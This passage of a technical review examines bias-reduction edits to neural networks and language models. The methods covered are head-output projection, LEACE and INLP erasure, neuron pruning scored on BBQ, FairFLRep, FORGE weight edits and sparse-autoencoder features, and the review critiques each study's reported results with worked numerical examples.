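The two averages are closely related because the average of g² equals G² plus the variance of g. Rankings by G, C and F are therefore very similar, with correlations above 0.9.

None of these scores compares the two sentences in a pair. A head that matters equally for predicting "he" and "she" can rank highest, so the ranking identifies heads that matter for predicting pronouns, whether or not they contribute to the gap.

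### Removing four directions from a head's output

For each selected head, ROBIN takes up to 400 pairs and subtracts the head's output at the pronoun in one sentence from its output in the other. In the models tested, each difference is a list of 64 numbers. The differences form the rows of a matrix D. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction v along which these rows are largest overall, meaning the unit vector that makes the length of Dv as large as possible. The next direction does the same among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. ROBIN keeps four directions as the rows of a matrix V and replaces the head's output x with

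x′ = x − VᵀVx.

Here Vx measures how far x extends along each direction, and Vᵀ turns these amounts back into a vector, which ROBIN subtracts.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (2, 1) at "he" and (1.4, 0.2) at "she". The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so V can be the single row (0.6, 0.8). For "he",

Vx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

VᵀVx = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)

x′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

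For "she", Vx is 1, so x′ = (1.4, 0.2) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The two outputs are identical after the edit, but they keep whatever the head encodes perpendicular to the removed direction. Zeroing the head would also make them identical, but both would be (0, 0).

Removing directions leaves a useful signal unchanged only if the signal is perpendicular to all of them. For a single direction, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a general formula in which projecting one unit vector out of another leaves a squared length of 1 − ρ², where ρ is their inner product. In the example, a useful signal along the first axis has ρ = 0.6 with the removed direction, so it keeps 80% of its length.

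ROBIN makes the models 7% to 11% slower when it edits 20 heads. Since the projection is linear, a developer could multiply it into the layer's output matrix in advance to avoid this slowdown.

### Zeroing and projection with 20 heads

Jahan tested two models that fill in masked words, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, and two that predict the next token, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The table gives the WinoBias gap followed by the language-modelling loss, which here means perplexity or a version of it adapted to masked words.

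| Model | Unedited | Zeroing, ranked by G | Zeroing, ranked by C | ROBIN's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 / 13.56 | 2.15 / 25.16 | 2.15 / 25.16 | 2.51 / 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 / 12.11 | 20.73 / 13.43 | 27.08 / 15.93 | 19.14 / 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 / 126.23 | 4.49 / 311.88 | 4.18 / 250.00 | 6.95 / 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 / 71.35 | 10.50 / 96.31 | 10.50 / 96.31 | 9.78 / 75.59 |

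On BERT, projection reduces the gap by more than half and leaves the loss almost unchanged. On GPT-2, projection leaves a slightly smaller gap than zeroing does and raises the loss by 6%, compared with 35% for zeroing. Jahan writes that zeroing can raise GPT-2's loss up to eightfold, which does not match the published figures for 20 heads. On the two distilled models, zeroing reduces the gap more than projection does but also raises the loss much more. These models have only 72 heads each, so zeroing 20 removes more than a quarter of them.

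Two edits may give different results because they target different heads, or because one removes whole heads and the other removes only part of their output. Here, any two of the rankings share 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads, so the amount removed from each head probably explains most of the difference. On DistilBERT and GPT-2, it may explain all of it. The two zeroing methods have identical results on those models, which suggests that they selected the same 20 heads. If so, ROBIN must have selected them too, because a head that scores higher than another on both G and C also scores higher on their sum.

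On BERT, the gap differs by more than 6 points between the two zeroing methods, so choosing a few different heads can affect it. Zeroing the 20 heads that ROBIN selected would have settled the question for all four models.

Zeroing removes more from each head than projection does, so it is the stronger edit when both methods edit the same number of heads. On DistilGPT-2, zeroing fewer than 20 heads might match the gap that projection achieves, with a lower loss than zeroing 20. A fair comparison would use each method's whole trade-off curve between gap and loss. Jahan varied the number of heads from 1 to 20 and found that editing 8 to 10 already produces much of the reduction in the gap.

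### Whether a smaller gap means less bias

The gap can shrink because a model becomes less confident about pronouns in general. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" fall from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.15, the gap falls from 30 to 15 percentage points, but "he" is still twice as likely. This could happen here because the ranking selects heads that matter for predicting pronouns. The loss on general text might not reveal it, since most words are not pronouns. Reporting the ratio of the two probabilities would help rule it out.

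The gap is also an indirect measure of stereotypes about occupations. A model that gave "he" a probability of 0.73 and "she" 0.27 in every sentence, regardless of the occupation, would have a gap of 46, about the same as BERT's.

StereoSet, Jahan's second benchmark, pairs stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones about gender, race, profession or religion. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 means no preference. Jahan reports that the scores move in different directions depending on the model and category, but projection moves the overall score 0.7 to 1.5 points further from 50 in all four models. Zayed and colleagues warn that many sentences in benchmarks of this kind have problems with grammar, logic or relevance, so these small changes are weak evidence of harm, but they also don't show that the improvement extends beyond pronouns.

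Jahan uses the same WinoBias pairs to rank the heads, fit the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that this may favour the edit. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a study of other edits to language models, uses separate data for fitting an edit, training a classifier on the edited signals and testing that classifier. Separate pairs would have been better here, though fitting four directions to 400 pairs probably causes only mild overfitting. A larger concern is that all the pairs involve the same pronoun swap, so even success on new pairs would be little evidence that the edit works on other kinds of text.

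Jahan did not run a random control, so we don't know whether projection works better on the selected heads than on 20 random ones. Subtracting four random directions from the selected heads would be another useful control, since it would show whether the fitted directions matter.

### The origin of projection

Researchers first used projection to remove bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016 subtracted a direction based on differences such as "he" minus "she". Gonen and Goldberg later found that much of the information about gender remained.

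Ravfogel and colleagues proposed learning the directions instead, using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, project out the direction it uses, train a new classifier on the result, and repeat. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying words' gender associations had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was 54.4% after removing ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions based on hand-picked word pairs.

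Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors hides the attribute from linear classifiers about as well, and disturbs other relationships between words less.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same average vector. A linear score's average in a group depends only on the group's average vector, so if those vectors are equal, every linear score has the same average in each group. Under a convex loss, replacing the scores in a group with their average cannot increase the average loss, so guessing that shared average for every group does at least as well. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, a linear predictor can use the difference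 to beat a constant guess.

LEACE, the method proposed there, makes the smallest change that equalizes the averages, as measured by the mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no attribute, it replaces x with

x − σ · (σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ),

where μ is the mean of x, Σ is its covariance matrix and σ is its covariance with the attribute. Suppose x consists of two numbers, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is 0.5, and only a has different averages in the two groups. An ordinary projection sets a to 0. LEACE sets it to 0.5b, the best linear prediction of a from b. This prediction has the same average in both groups, and the mean squared change is 0.75 instead of 1.

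ROBIN lacks this guarantee because its four directions may not contain the whole difference between the averages, and it edits only some of the heads. It also removes everything along those directions, including what the two sentences have in common. In the two-number example, the outputs extend 2 and 1 units along the removed direction, so removal moves them by those amounts. Moving both to the average of 1.5 instead would change each output to (1.7, 0.6). They would still be identical, but each would move only half a unit.

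In *LEACE*, erasing linear information about parts of speech from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. As a control, erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the damage came from the specific directions erased.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a network with one hidden layer could still identify the words' gender associations with 85.0% accuracy. For example, groups with equal averages may still differ in spread, as they did in the artificial data that Venkatesh and colleagues used. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a more aggressive projection can reduce even nonlinear classifiers to nearly random accuracy. But the unwanted information becomes harder to recover only as the projection keeps fewer dimensions,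 which leaves less room for other information.

Equal averages over the whole population don't guarantee equal averages among people with the same true label. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for people with high incomes and 0 for everyone else, regardless of sex. In the skewed census sample, the score averages 2/3 for men and 1/3 for women, because those are the shares with high incomes. Erasure has to remove that difference, which it can do by making the score useless for predicting income or by making it depend on sex among people with the same income, for example by raising every woman's score by 1/3.

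He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores whenever the label and the attribute are associated. It is the linear version of the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds. They tested LEACE on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute was the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After erasure, a classifier using the edited signals could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though its overall accuracy at detecting tubes was worse than that of a guess based on the diagnosis alone. The researchers therefore modified LEACE to equalize the averages within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost on the task.

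Any classifier that uses the edited signals can also adapt to them. *LEACE* describes an experiment in which a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender reduced the typical difference between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the edited signals raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

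Later layers can also recover erased information. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed a quantity related to spatial extent from the average of the signals at all positions. Within one attention sub-layer, a linear predictor could recover the quantity nearly as well as without the edit. The erasure constrained only the average, so the signals at individual positions could still contain the information needed to reconstruct the quantity.

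## Zeroing neurons or changing their weights

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list of numbers separately. These blocks contain many more neurons than there are heads. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has 131,072 of them. *Fairness Pruning* zeroes the weights of the few neurons that respond most strongly to a demographic attribute. Other methods keep every neuron and search for better weights.

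### Scoring neurons with paired prompts

The method uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single attribute. In one pair, a job applicant is Christian in one prompt and Muslim in the other, and both prompts end just before the interviewer's thoughts. The 70 English pairs and 100 Spanish pairs cover age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. Both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

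In the models tested, each feed-forward neuron has three sets of weights. If x is the list of numbers that enters the block, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where g and u are two sets of incoming weights. The function SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) passes large positive values on almost unchanged and nearly blocks large negative ones. The neuron multiplies its outgoing weights d by a and adds the result to the token's signal. The method records a just before this multiplication, where the two incoming parts have already combined. It averages a over all the tokens in a prompt to get ā, and then computes

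score = average over pairs of |ā(first prompt) − ā(second prompt)|.

For example, if ā is 0.5 and 0.2 on one pair and 0.1 and 0.5 on another, the score is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. The neuron responded more to the first group in one pair and to the second group in the other, but the score doesn't show this because it averages absolute differences.

To remove a neuron, the method sets g, u and d to zero. Setting any one of them to zero would have the same effect on the output.

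A high score means that a neuron's activation changes with the attribute, whether or not the output depends on that change. For example, a neuron that only detects the word "Muslim" could score highly. The score also doesn't account for the size of the outgoing weights, so, as with the edge flows in small classifiers, rescaling a neuron can change its score without changing what the network computes.

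This makes it hard to interpret one of the main findings, that the last layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. The models may process these attributes mainly in the last layer, or activations may just be larger there. Dividing each score by the neuron's typical activation would help distinguish these explanations.

*Fairness Pruning* also reports that at least two thirds of the top neurons for each category are unique to that category. The published overlaps do not support this. They use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. If two sets of n neurons share s of them, the index is

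J = s / (2n − s).

An index of 0.3 means the sets share about 46% of their neurons. In the Llama models, the index for the top 1% of neurons ranges from 0.204 to 0.324, so any two categories share between a third and a half of these neurons.

### Effects on BBQ

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In an ambiguous question, the text doesn't say which of two people did something, so the right answer is that there is not enough information. In a disambiguated question, the text does say. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

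(stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all questions.

Zero means no preference, and a negative score means that the model leans against the stereotype. A similar score applies to disambiguated questions.

The experiments removed between 1 and 40 neurons from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models and from Salamandra-2B, which was trained on much more Spanish. The table gives the scores for English questions about religion after removing the neurons that scored highest for religion.

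| Model | Neurons removed | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowers the ambiguous score, but removing 40 raises it above its original value. In the larger model, removing five neurons raises bias slightly, removing 20 lowers it sharply, and the disambiguated score changes sign.

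The next table gives the overall BBQ scores of Llama-3.2-1B for each category used to choose the neurons.

| Category and number of neurons | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70% | 1.75% |
| Religion, 1 | 1.82% | 1.68% |
| Religion, 5 | 2.15% | 1.92% |
| Religion, 40 | 1.63% | 1.94% |
| Age, 5 | 1.89% | 1.59% |
| Age, 10 | 1.48% | 2.09% |
| Age, 20 | 1.35% | 1.84% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5 | 1.97% | 2.05% |
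| Race or ethnicity, 20 | 1.59% | 2.01% |

None of these edits lowers both scores. In six of the eight experiments, one score rises while the other falls.

Some of these changes involve very few answers. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so a drop from 5.33% to 3.67% is a net difference of ten answers. Five answers switching from the stereotyped person to the other one could cause it. The largest drop, from 6.00% to 1.50%, would take only about 14 such switches.

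*Fairness Pruning* concludes that the selected neurons influence how the models treat these attributes. That is plausible, but the paper had no random control, so we don't know how many answers would switch after removing 20 other neurons from the same layers. Some Spanish results suggest the number might not be small. Removing the five neurons that scored highest for age from Salamandra-2B moved its ambiguous score for religion from −9.72% to −14.81%, while removing 20 moved it to −7.87%. *Fairness Pruning* attributes this to overlap between the categories, but disrupting the model in general could produce the same pattern.

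One neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B scored 32% higher for religion than any other. Removing it changed the overall BBQ scores by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the model continued five of nine test prompts exactly as before. *Fairness Pruning* suggests that other neurons compensate for its loss. Alternatively, the neuron may respond strongly to religion but have little effect on the output.

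### Why removing more neurons can reverse the effect

*Fairness Pruning* attributes the reversals to the score's lack of a sign: neurons that push the model towards a stereotype and neurons that push it away can both score highly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each neuron adds a fixed amount to a model's preference for stereotyped answers. The total preference is 6, and the four neurons with the highest scores are as follows.

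| Neuron | Score | Contribution to the preference | Preference once this neuron and those above it are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +3 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | +2 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | −4 | 5 |
| D | 0.6 | −3 | 8 |

Removing A and B nearly eliminates the preference. Removing C and D as well makes the preference stronger than it was originally, because these two neurons were reducing it. A signed score would select only A and B. It would still need a stopping point, because the remaining neurons contribute 8 in total, and removing every neuron that pushes towards the stereotype would leave a strong preference in the other direction.

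*Fairness Pruning* proposes to obtain a signed score from pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased response. However, the sign of the change in activation is not enough. If a neuron is more active for "Muslim" than for "Christian", its outgoing weights may make a hostile continuation either more or less likely. For a small change, the neuron's contribution is approximately

(change in activation) × (effect of one unit of activation on the output).

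If a neuron's activation is 0.5 higher for "Muslim" and each unit of activation raises the score of a hostile word by 2, the neuron adds 1 to the difference between the prompts. If each unit lowers the word's score by 2, the neuron subtracts 1. *Fairness Pruning* would give the neuron the same score in both cases. A useful signed score needs both the difference in activation and the activation's effect on the word's score, which depends on the rest of the network.

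### A directional score in BERT

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, use a score that does have a direction. They used a language model to help build 1,018 stereotyped associations from an existing benchmark, and generated ten prompts for each. A typical prompt says that some group lacks a work ethic and leaves the group's name blank, and the stereotyped answer is "young people".

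They then measure how much each feed-forward neuron in BERT contributes to the probability of that answer, using a technique called integrated gradients. Let P(s) be the probability of the stereotyped answer when the neuron's activation is s, and let a be its actual activation. The attribution score is

a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0),

where P′ is the slope of P. In words, the technique raises the activation gradually from zero to its actual value and adds up the effects along the way. For a single neuron, the exact result is the probability that would be lost by setting it to zero. If the probability is 0.30 with the neuron and 0.22 without it, the score is 0.08. A neuron that makes the stereotyped answer less likely has a negative score and is not a candidate for removal.

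On average, the method found one to three neurons per association. Voria and colleagues set between 13 and 20 neurons to zero in a typical experiment and measured the model's perplexity on the stereotyped answers. Perplexity rose consistently, which means the answers became less likely.

*Fairness Pruning* attributes the contrast between its results and those of Voria and colleagues to the directional score. That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiments also measure different things. Voria and colleagues choose neurons that support a particular answer and then check whether that answer becomes less likely, apparently on the same prompts. BBQ instead compares two possible answers on questions that were not used to choose the neurons. In BERT, the names of other groups might have become less likely too. If so, the model would be worse at filling in the blank but no less biased.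 Voria and colleagues could have tested this, because the original benchmark pairs each stereotyped sentence with a version about another group.

Their results on control prompts, which express stereotypes from other categories, are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. In the version of BERT with the largest effect, the published ratio for the increase in perplexity is 2.34 on the target prompts and 2.03 on the controls. In the other three versions without fine-tuning, the target ratios are 1.71 to 1.93 and the control ratios 1.30 to 1.42. The edit therefore affects the target stereotypes more, but its effect is far from limited to them. Voria and colleagues did not compare the edit with removing random neurons either.

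### Whether small losses of ability show a precise edit

*Fairness Pruning* reports that Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its general ability across four edits, based on five measures of language modelling, knowledge and reasoning. Perplexity, initially 11.99, rose by 0.03 to 0.13 after each edit, while the other measures rose or fell by at most about 2%. According to the paper, this confirms that demographic attributes and general abilities depend on largely separate circuits.

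A much simpler explanation for the small loss of ability is that the edits were tiny. The ability tests covered edits of 5 and 20 neurons, and even the larger ones removed only 0.015% of the feed-forward neurons. The tests did not cover the 40-neuron edit, which increased bias on questions about religion. Removing 20 random neurons would probably leave these abilities almost intact too. To show that the edit is selective, researchers would have to find that it changes bias more than a random edit with a similar loss of ability.

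Percentages of retained accuracy can also make losses look smaller than they are. Llama-3.2-1B scores 32% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. Random guessing would score 25%, so a model reduced to guessing would still retain 78% of its original accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the largest loss was 0.77 percentage points, or about 2% of the model's accuracy. But the model had scored only 12 points above guessing, so it lost about 6% of that advantage.

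Much larger edits do not necessarily reduce bias more. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) compared methods that zero up to 40% of individual weights in three language models. They tested whether summaries of political tweets and product reviews represented the different opinions in fair proportion. Fairness generally declined as they removed more weights. Their own method removes weights whose inputs are weak but whose gradients are large, and it usually preserved fairness as well as or better than the alternatives. The method ignores the gradient's sign, so it cannot distinguish weights that make a summary more one-sided from weights that make it less so.

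### Searching for new weights in the last layer

Weights can also be set to values other than zero. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) selects weights in a classifier's last layer and searches for values that make its predictions fairer. It builds on Arachne, an earlier tool for repairing wrong predictions.

It begins with a separate repair dataset, which it divides into correct and incorrect predictions for each group. For every weight in the last layer, it calculates two quantities. One is the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the error would change with the weight. The other, called forward impact, estimates how much the weight influences the output:

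forward impact = (weight's share of the total input to its output unit) × (effect of that unit on the final output).

Each quantity, written q below, then goes into a score. When the task is to predict the attribute itself, such as sex from a photograph, the score is

R · q(wrong, A) / (1 + q(wrong, B)) − S · q(right, A) / (1 + q(right, B)),

where A is the group the network treats worse and B is the other group. The published formulas for R and S simplify to two ratios. R is the error rate of group A divided by that of group B, and S is the accuracy of group B divided by that of group A.

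In an example from Openja and colleagues, a network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so R = 0.6/0.2 = 3 and S = 0.8/0.4 = 2. Suppose that a weight has a gradient of 0.8 on the misclassified women, 0.2 on the misclassified men and 0.1 on the correctly classified people of each sex. Its score is

3 × 0.8/1.2 − 2 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 1.82.

A weight with a gradient of 0.5 in all four cases scores only 0.33. But if the gradients are very small, the denominators are all close to 1, and the second group barely affects the score.

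The method selects a weight to change if no other weight scores higher on both gradient and forward impact. It then searches for new values for the selected weights using particle swarm optimization, which starts with 100 candidates, each a complete set of new values. In every round, each candidate moves towards the best values it has found so far and the best values any candidate has found. The search stops after 100 rounds, or after ten rounds without improvement.

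The search optimizes only a chosen measure of fairness on the repair data, not accuracy. If that measure is statistical parity, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer gets a perfect score. Starting near the existing weights makes this outcome less likely, but the objective doesn't rule it out.

### Better fairness, but often lower accuracy

Openja and colleagues tested the method on four collections of face photographs and four tables of personal data, including census records and criminal histories. They ran every experiment 30 times and measured the results on separate test data. One comparison covers 32 cases, from two image classifiers trained to predict sex on each of four face datasets and scored on four measures of fairness.

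| Compared with | Fairness: better / tied / worse | Accuracy: better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 29 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 3 / 19 |
| Arachne's choice of weights, with the fairness search | 7 / 23 / 2 | 4 / 26 / 2 |

The method is usually fairer than Arachne but often less accurate, as expected, since Arachne is designed to correct mistakes and the new search ignores them. The second comparison keeps the fairness search and changes only how the method selects weights. In 23 of the 32 cases, the difference in fairness was negligible or not statistically significant. Most of the fairness advantage over Arachne therefore seems to come from the search for new values, with little from the new way of selecting weights.

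The choice of weights mattered more when the unwanted attribute differed from the label. When the network predicted sex and the unwanted attribute was age, the fairness search worsened all four measures on celebrity photographs if it used the weights Arachne chose. It did better with the weights chosen by the new method. Openja and colleagues conclude that both stages should take fairness into account. A comparison with randomly chosen last-layer weights would show how much either selection method contributes.

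The fairness measures also can't have their usual meaning in the 32 cases where the label is the attribute. A perfect classifier of sex labels every man "man" and no woman "man", which is the largest possible violation of statistical parity. The sensible goal in these cases is equal accuracy for both sexes.

One baseline for the tabular data retrains the whole network with additional examples. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data would have been a closer comparison. Like the weight search, it keeps all the network's existing features and changes only how the network combines them, but it also rewards correct predictions.

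### Editing the output of a language model

Hsu and colleagues change weights in language models with a method called FORGE. Like Zayed and colleagues, they measure bias by how much toxicity differs between texts about different groups.

FORGE begins with a prompt that leads to toxic text. A toxicity classifier rates the continuation after every token, and FORGE finds where the rating first exceeds 0.1. It then removes each of the last five tokens in turn to see which contributes most. At that token's position, it tries the 30 most likely alternatives and divides them into toxic and acceptable ones. The most likely acceptable token becomes the target.

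One version of FORGE edits the model's output matrix W. If h is the list of numbers at the chosen position, the model gives each token the score w · h, where w is that token's row of W. Suppose the toxic token scores 5.2 and the target token scores 4.8. FORGE requires the target to score at least 0.1 higher than the toxic token, so the edit must raise the target's score relative to the toxic token's by at least 0.5.

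It restricts the change to the form

ΔW = UA,

where U contains four fixed directions taken from W, and A contains the numbers that FORGE can choose. This is a low-rank edit. In GPT-2, the output matrix has about 38.6 million entries, but A has only 3,072. The difference between two scores depends linearly on A, so an optimization program can find the smallest A that satisfies all the requirements exactly. Other requirements keep the model's preferred tokens in place on neutral prompts about topics such as the weather, and at positions that FORGE has already repaired.

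The other version changes weights in the feed-forward blocks. It restricts the edit to input directions that neutral text hardly uses, known as a null space, so the model should behave almost as before on neutral text.

In both versions, FORGE generates the whole continuation again after each edit. It keeps the edit if the toxicity rating has risen by no more than 0.02, and otherwise restores the old weights. This catches edits that merely move the toxic words to a later position. But FORGE runs this test only on the prompt under repair, and the test does not measure differences between groups or general ability.

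It also made little difference on GPT-2, because only 9 of the 42 repair prompts needed an edit and the low-rank version passed the test in 16 of 17 attempts. Most of its success therefore comes from the choice of tokens and the edit itself.

Hsu and colleagues evaluated the models on 1,886 other prompts about gender. The table shows the reduction in bias, followed by the increase in perplexity.

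| Model | Low-rank edit | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3% / 7.4% | 94.1% / 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0% / 6.9% | 77.5% / 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.9% / 6.3% | 77.8% / 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.0% / 20.4% | 99.5% / 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4% / 11.9% | 98.7% / 10.5% |

The comparison is fairly controlled because both versions use the same prompts, the same procedure for finding toxic tokens and the same acceptance test. The null-space edit is better on both measures for GPT-2 and the Llama models. On the Qwen models, the low-rank edit reduces bias more but also raises perplexity more.

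To explain this, Hsu and colleagues zeroed feed-forward blocks at different depths in two of the models and measured the drop in toxicity. In Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity fell most when the zeroed block was two thirds of the way through the network, at the edge of the range that the null-space version edits. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell most when the block was close to the output, where the low-rank version acts. Two models are too few to establish the pattern, but the test might help choose where to edit.

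### Changing weights compared with removing heads

Hsu and colleagues also compare FORGE with Attention Pruning, which searches for a set of heads to remove. The table gives their results for GPT-2. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much the bias fell relative to the average toxicity.

| Method | Reduction in bias | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in perplexity | Reduction in bias relative to toxicity |
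|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Pruning | 73.9% | 66.0% | 19.2% | 23% |
| FORGE, low-rank edit | 72.3% | 70.9% | 7.4% | 5% |
| FORGE, null-space edit | 94.1% | 91.4% | 3.1% | 31% |

The null-space edit is clearly best on all these measures. The low-rank edit reduces bias slightly less than Attention Pruning does, but raises perplexity less than half as much.

Most of the reduction in bias comes from making the text less toxic overall, which shrinks the differences between groups in proportion. The null-space edit reduces bias somewhat more than this effect alone would, and the low-rank edit hardly more. A developer who wants less toxic text may find this acceptable, but it is weak evidence that FORGE has found the cause of the unequal treatment.

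The comparison uses the same model and measures for all three methods, but Hsu and colleagues don't give the settings for Attention Pruning or say who ran it. In the original experiments by Dasu and colleagues, Attention Pruning reduced gender bias in GPT-2 by only 37%, half the reduction that Hsu and colleagues report, with a similar increase in perplexity. The two studies use different toxicity classifiers, which may explain some of the difference. The baseline at least does not look artificially weak, since it did better here than in the original study.

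Attention Pruning has a setting that balances bias against perplexity, and FORGE limits the number and size of its edits. The comparison shows only one point on each method's trade-off curve. With a different setting, Attention Pruning might increase perplexity less, but the increase would have to be much smaller to match that of the null-space edit.

The methods also act on different parts of the network, choose their targets differently and optimize different objectives, so the result doesn't show whether changing weights is generally better than removing components. A direct test would be to search for the best strength, including zero, for each head that Attention Pruning selects, under the same objective.

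## Features chosen by correlation or by estimated effect

Removing a neuron also removes everything else it does. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that one neuron in Pythia-70M, a small language model, responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences and also to capital letters and numbers. The neuron affected a classifier meant to recognise professions, but the researchers could not tell whether it contributed more to recognising professions or gender, so they had no good basis for deciding whether to remove it.

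One explanation for such neurons is that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons. Only a few of these things matter in any one text, so training can give each its own direction (a particular combination of neurons) and let the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons represent three things, with the directions (1, 0) for "hospital", (0, 1) for "university" and (0.6, 0.8) for "female". The first neuron is active for both "hospital" and "female", so setting it to zero deletes "hospital" and distorts "female".

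### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a signal x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε,

where each vᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, fᵢ is the strength with which that direction is active, b is a constant and ε is the error that remains. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature, and the whole collection a dictionary. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the signal has numbers, so a signal of 512 numbers gets 32,768 features. Training minimizes

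size of ε + λ · (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|),

where λ sets the penalty for using features. In the example, the autoencoder could write the signal (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 units of "hospital" and 1.6 units of "university", which costs 2.8λ. It could also write it as 2 units of "female", which costs only 2λ, so the penalty favours the simpler description.

Ablating a feature means subtracting fᵢvᵢ from the signal and leaving the rest, including the error, unchanged. This can be more selective than projection. A signal with 1 unit of "hospital" and 2 units of "female" is (2.2, 1.6). Ablating "female" leaves (1, 0), which is all of the "hospital" part. Projecting out the "female" direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), because "hospital" lies partly along that direction. The advantage depends on the autoencoder correctly identifying which features were active.

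Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6. The features that mattered most for classifying biographies averaged 81.5, and the neurons that mattered most averaged 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features less clear.

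### Two selection rules in one model

A dictionary gives an editor better units to remove, but does not show which of them to choose. Shan and Mueller (2025) compared choosing them by an observational rule with choosing them by estimated causal effect in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They used Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model from Google for which dictionaries already existed.

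The correlation rule measures how closely each feature follows a demographic label:

r = cov(f, z) / (σ_f σ_z),

where f is the feature's activation, z is 1 if the label is, say, "Asian" and 0 otherwise, and σ_f and σ_z are their standard deviations. The features with the largest |r| rank highest. In the main experiments, z records the label that the model goes on to write, so a correlated feature may reflect the model's answer more than the input.

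The attribution rule estimates how much the answer depends on the feature:

effect = log p(answer) − log p(answer with f set to 0).

Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Shan and Mueller use integrated gradients. Voria and colleagues used the same method for neurons, but Shan and Mueller raise the features together.

Raising the features together helps detect the effects of redundant features. Suppose two features both have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing both lowers the output by 1, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removed one feature at a time would give both a score of zero. When the features rise together, the output increases only during the first half of the path, so its average slope with respect to each feature is 0.5 and each feature gets a score of 0.5.

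The two rules can disagree for the same reasons that flow and pruning can in the small classifiers. Shan and Mueller therefore tried four sets: the top 100 features per layer by attribution, the top 100 by correlation, the features in both sets (the intersection), and the attribution features outside the correlation set (the difference). They thought the intersection might represent bias most precisely. They describe editing every other layer, so removing 100 features from each edited layer removes about 2,000 from a 42-layer model.

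Like *Fairness Pruning*, both rules rank features by absolute value, so they ignore direction. The attribution rule also looks for features that support the model's answer, whether or not that answer is stereotyped.

### Names as a control task

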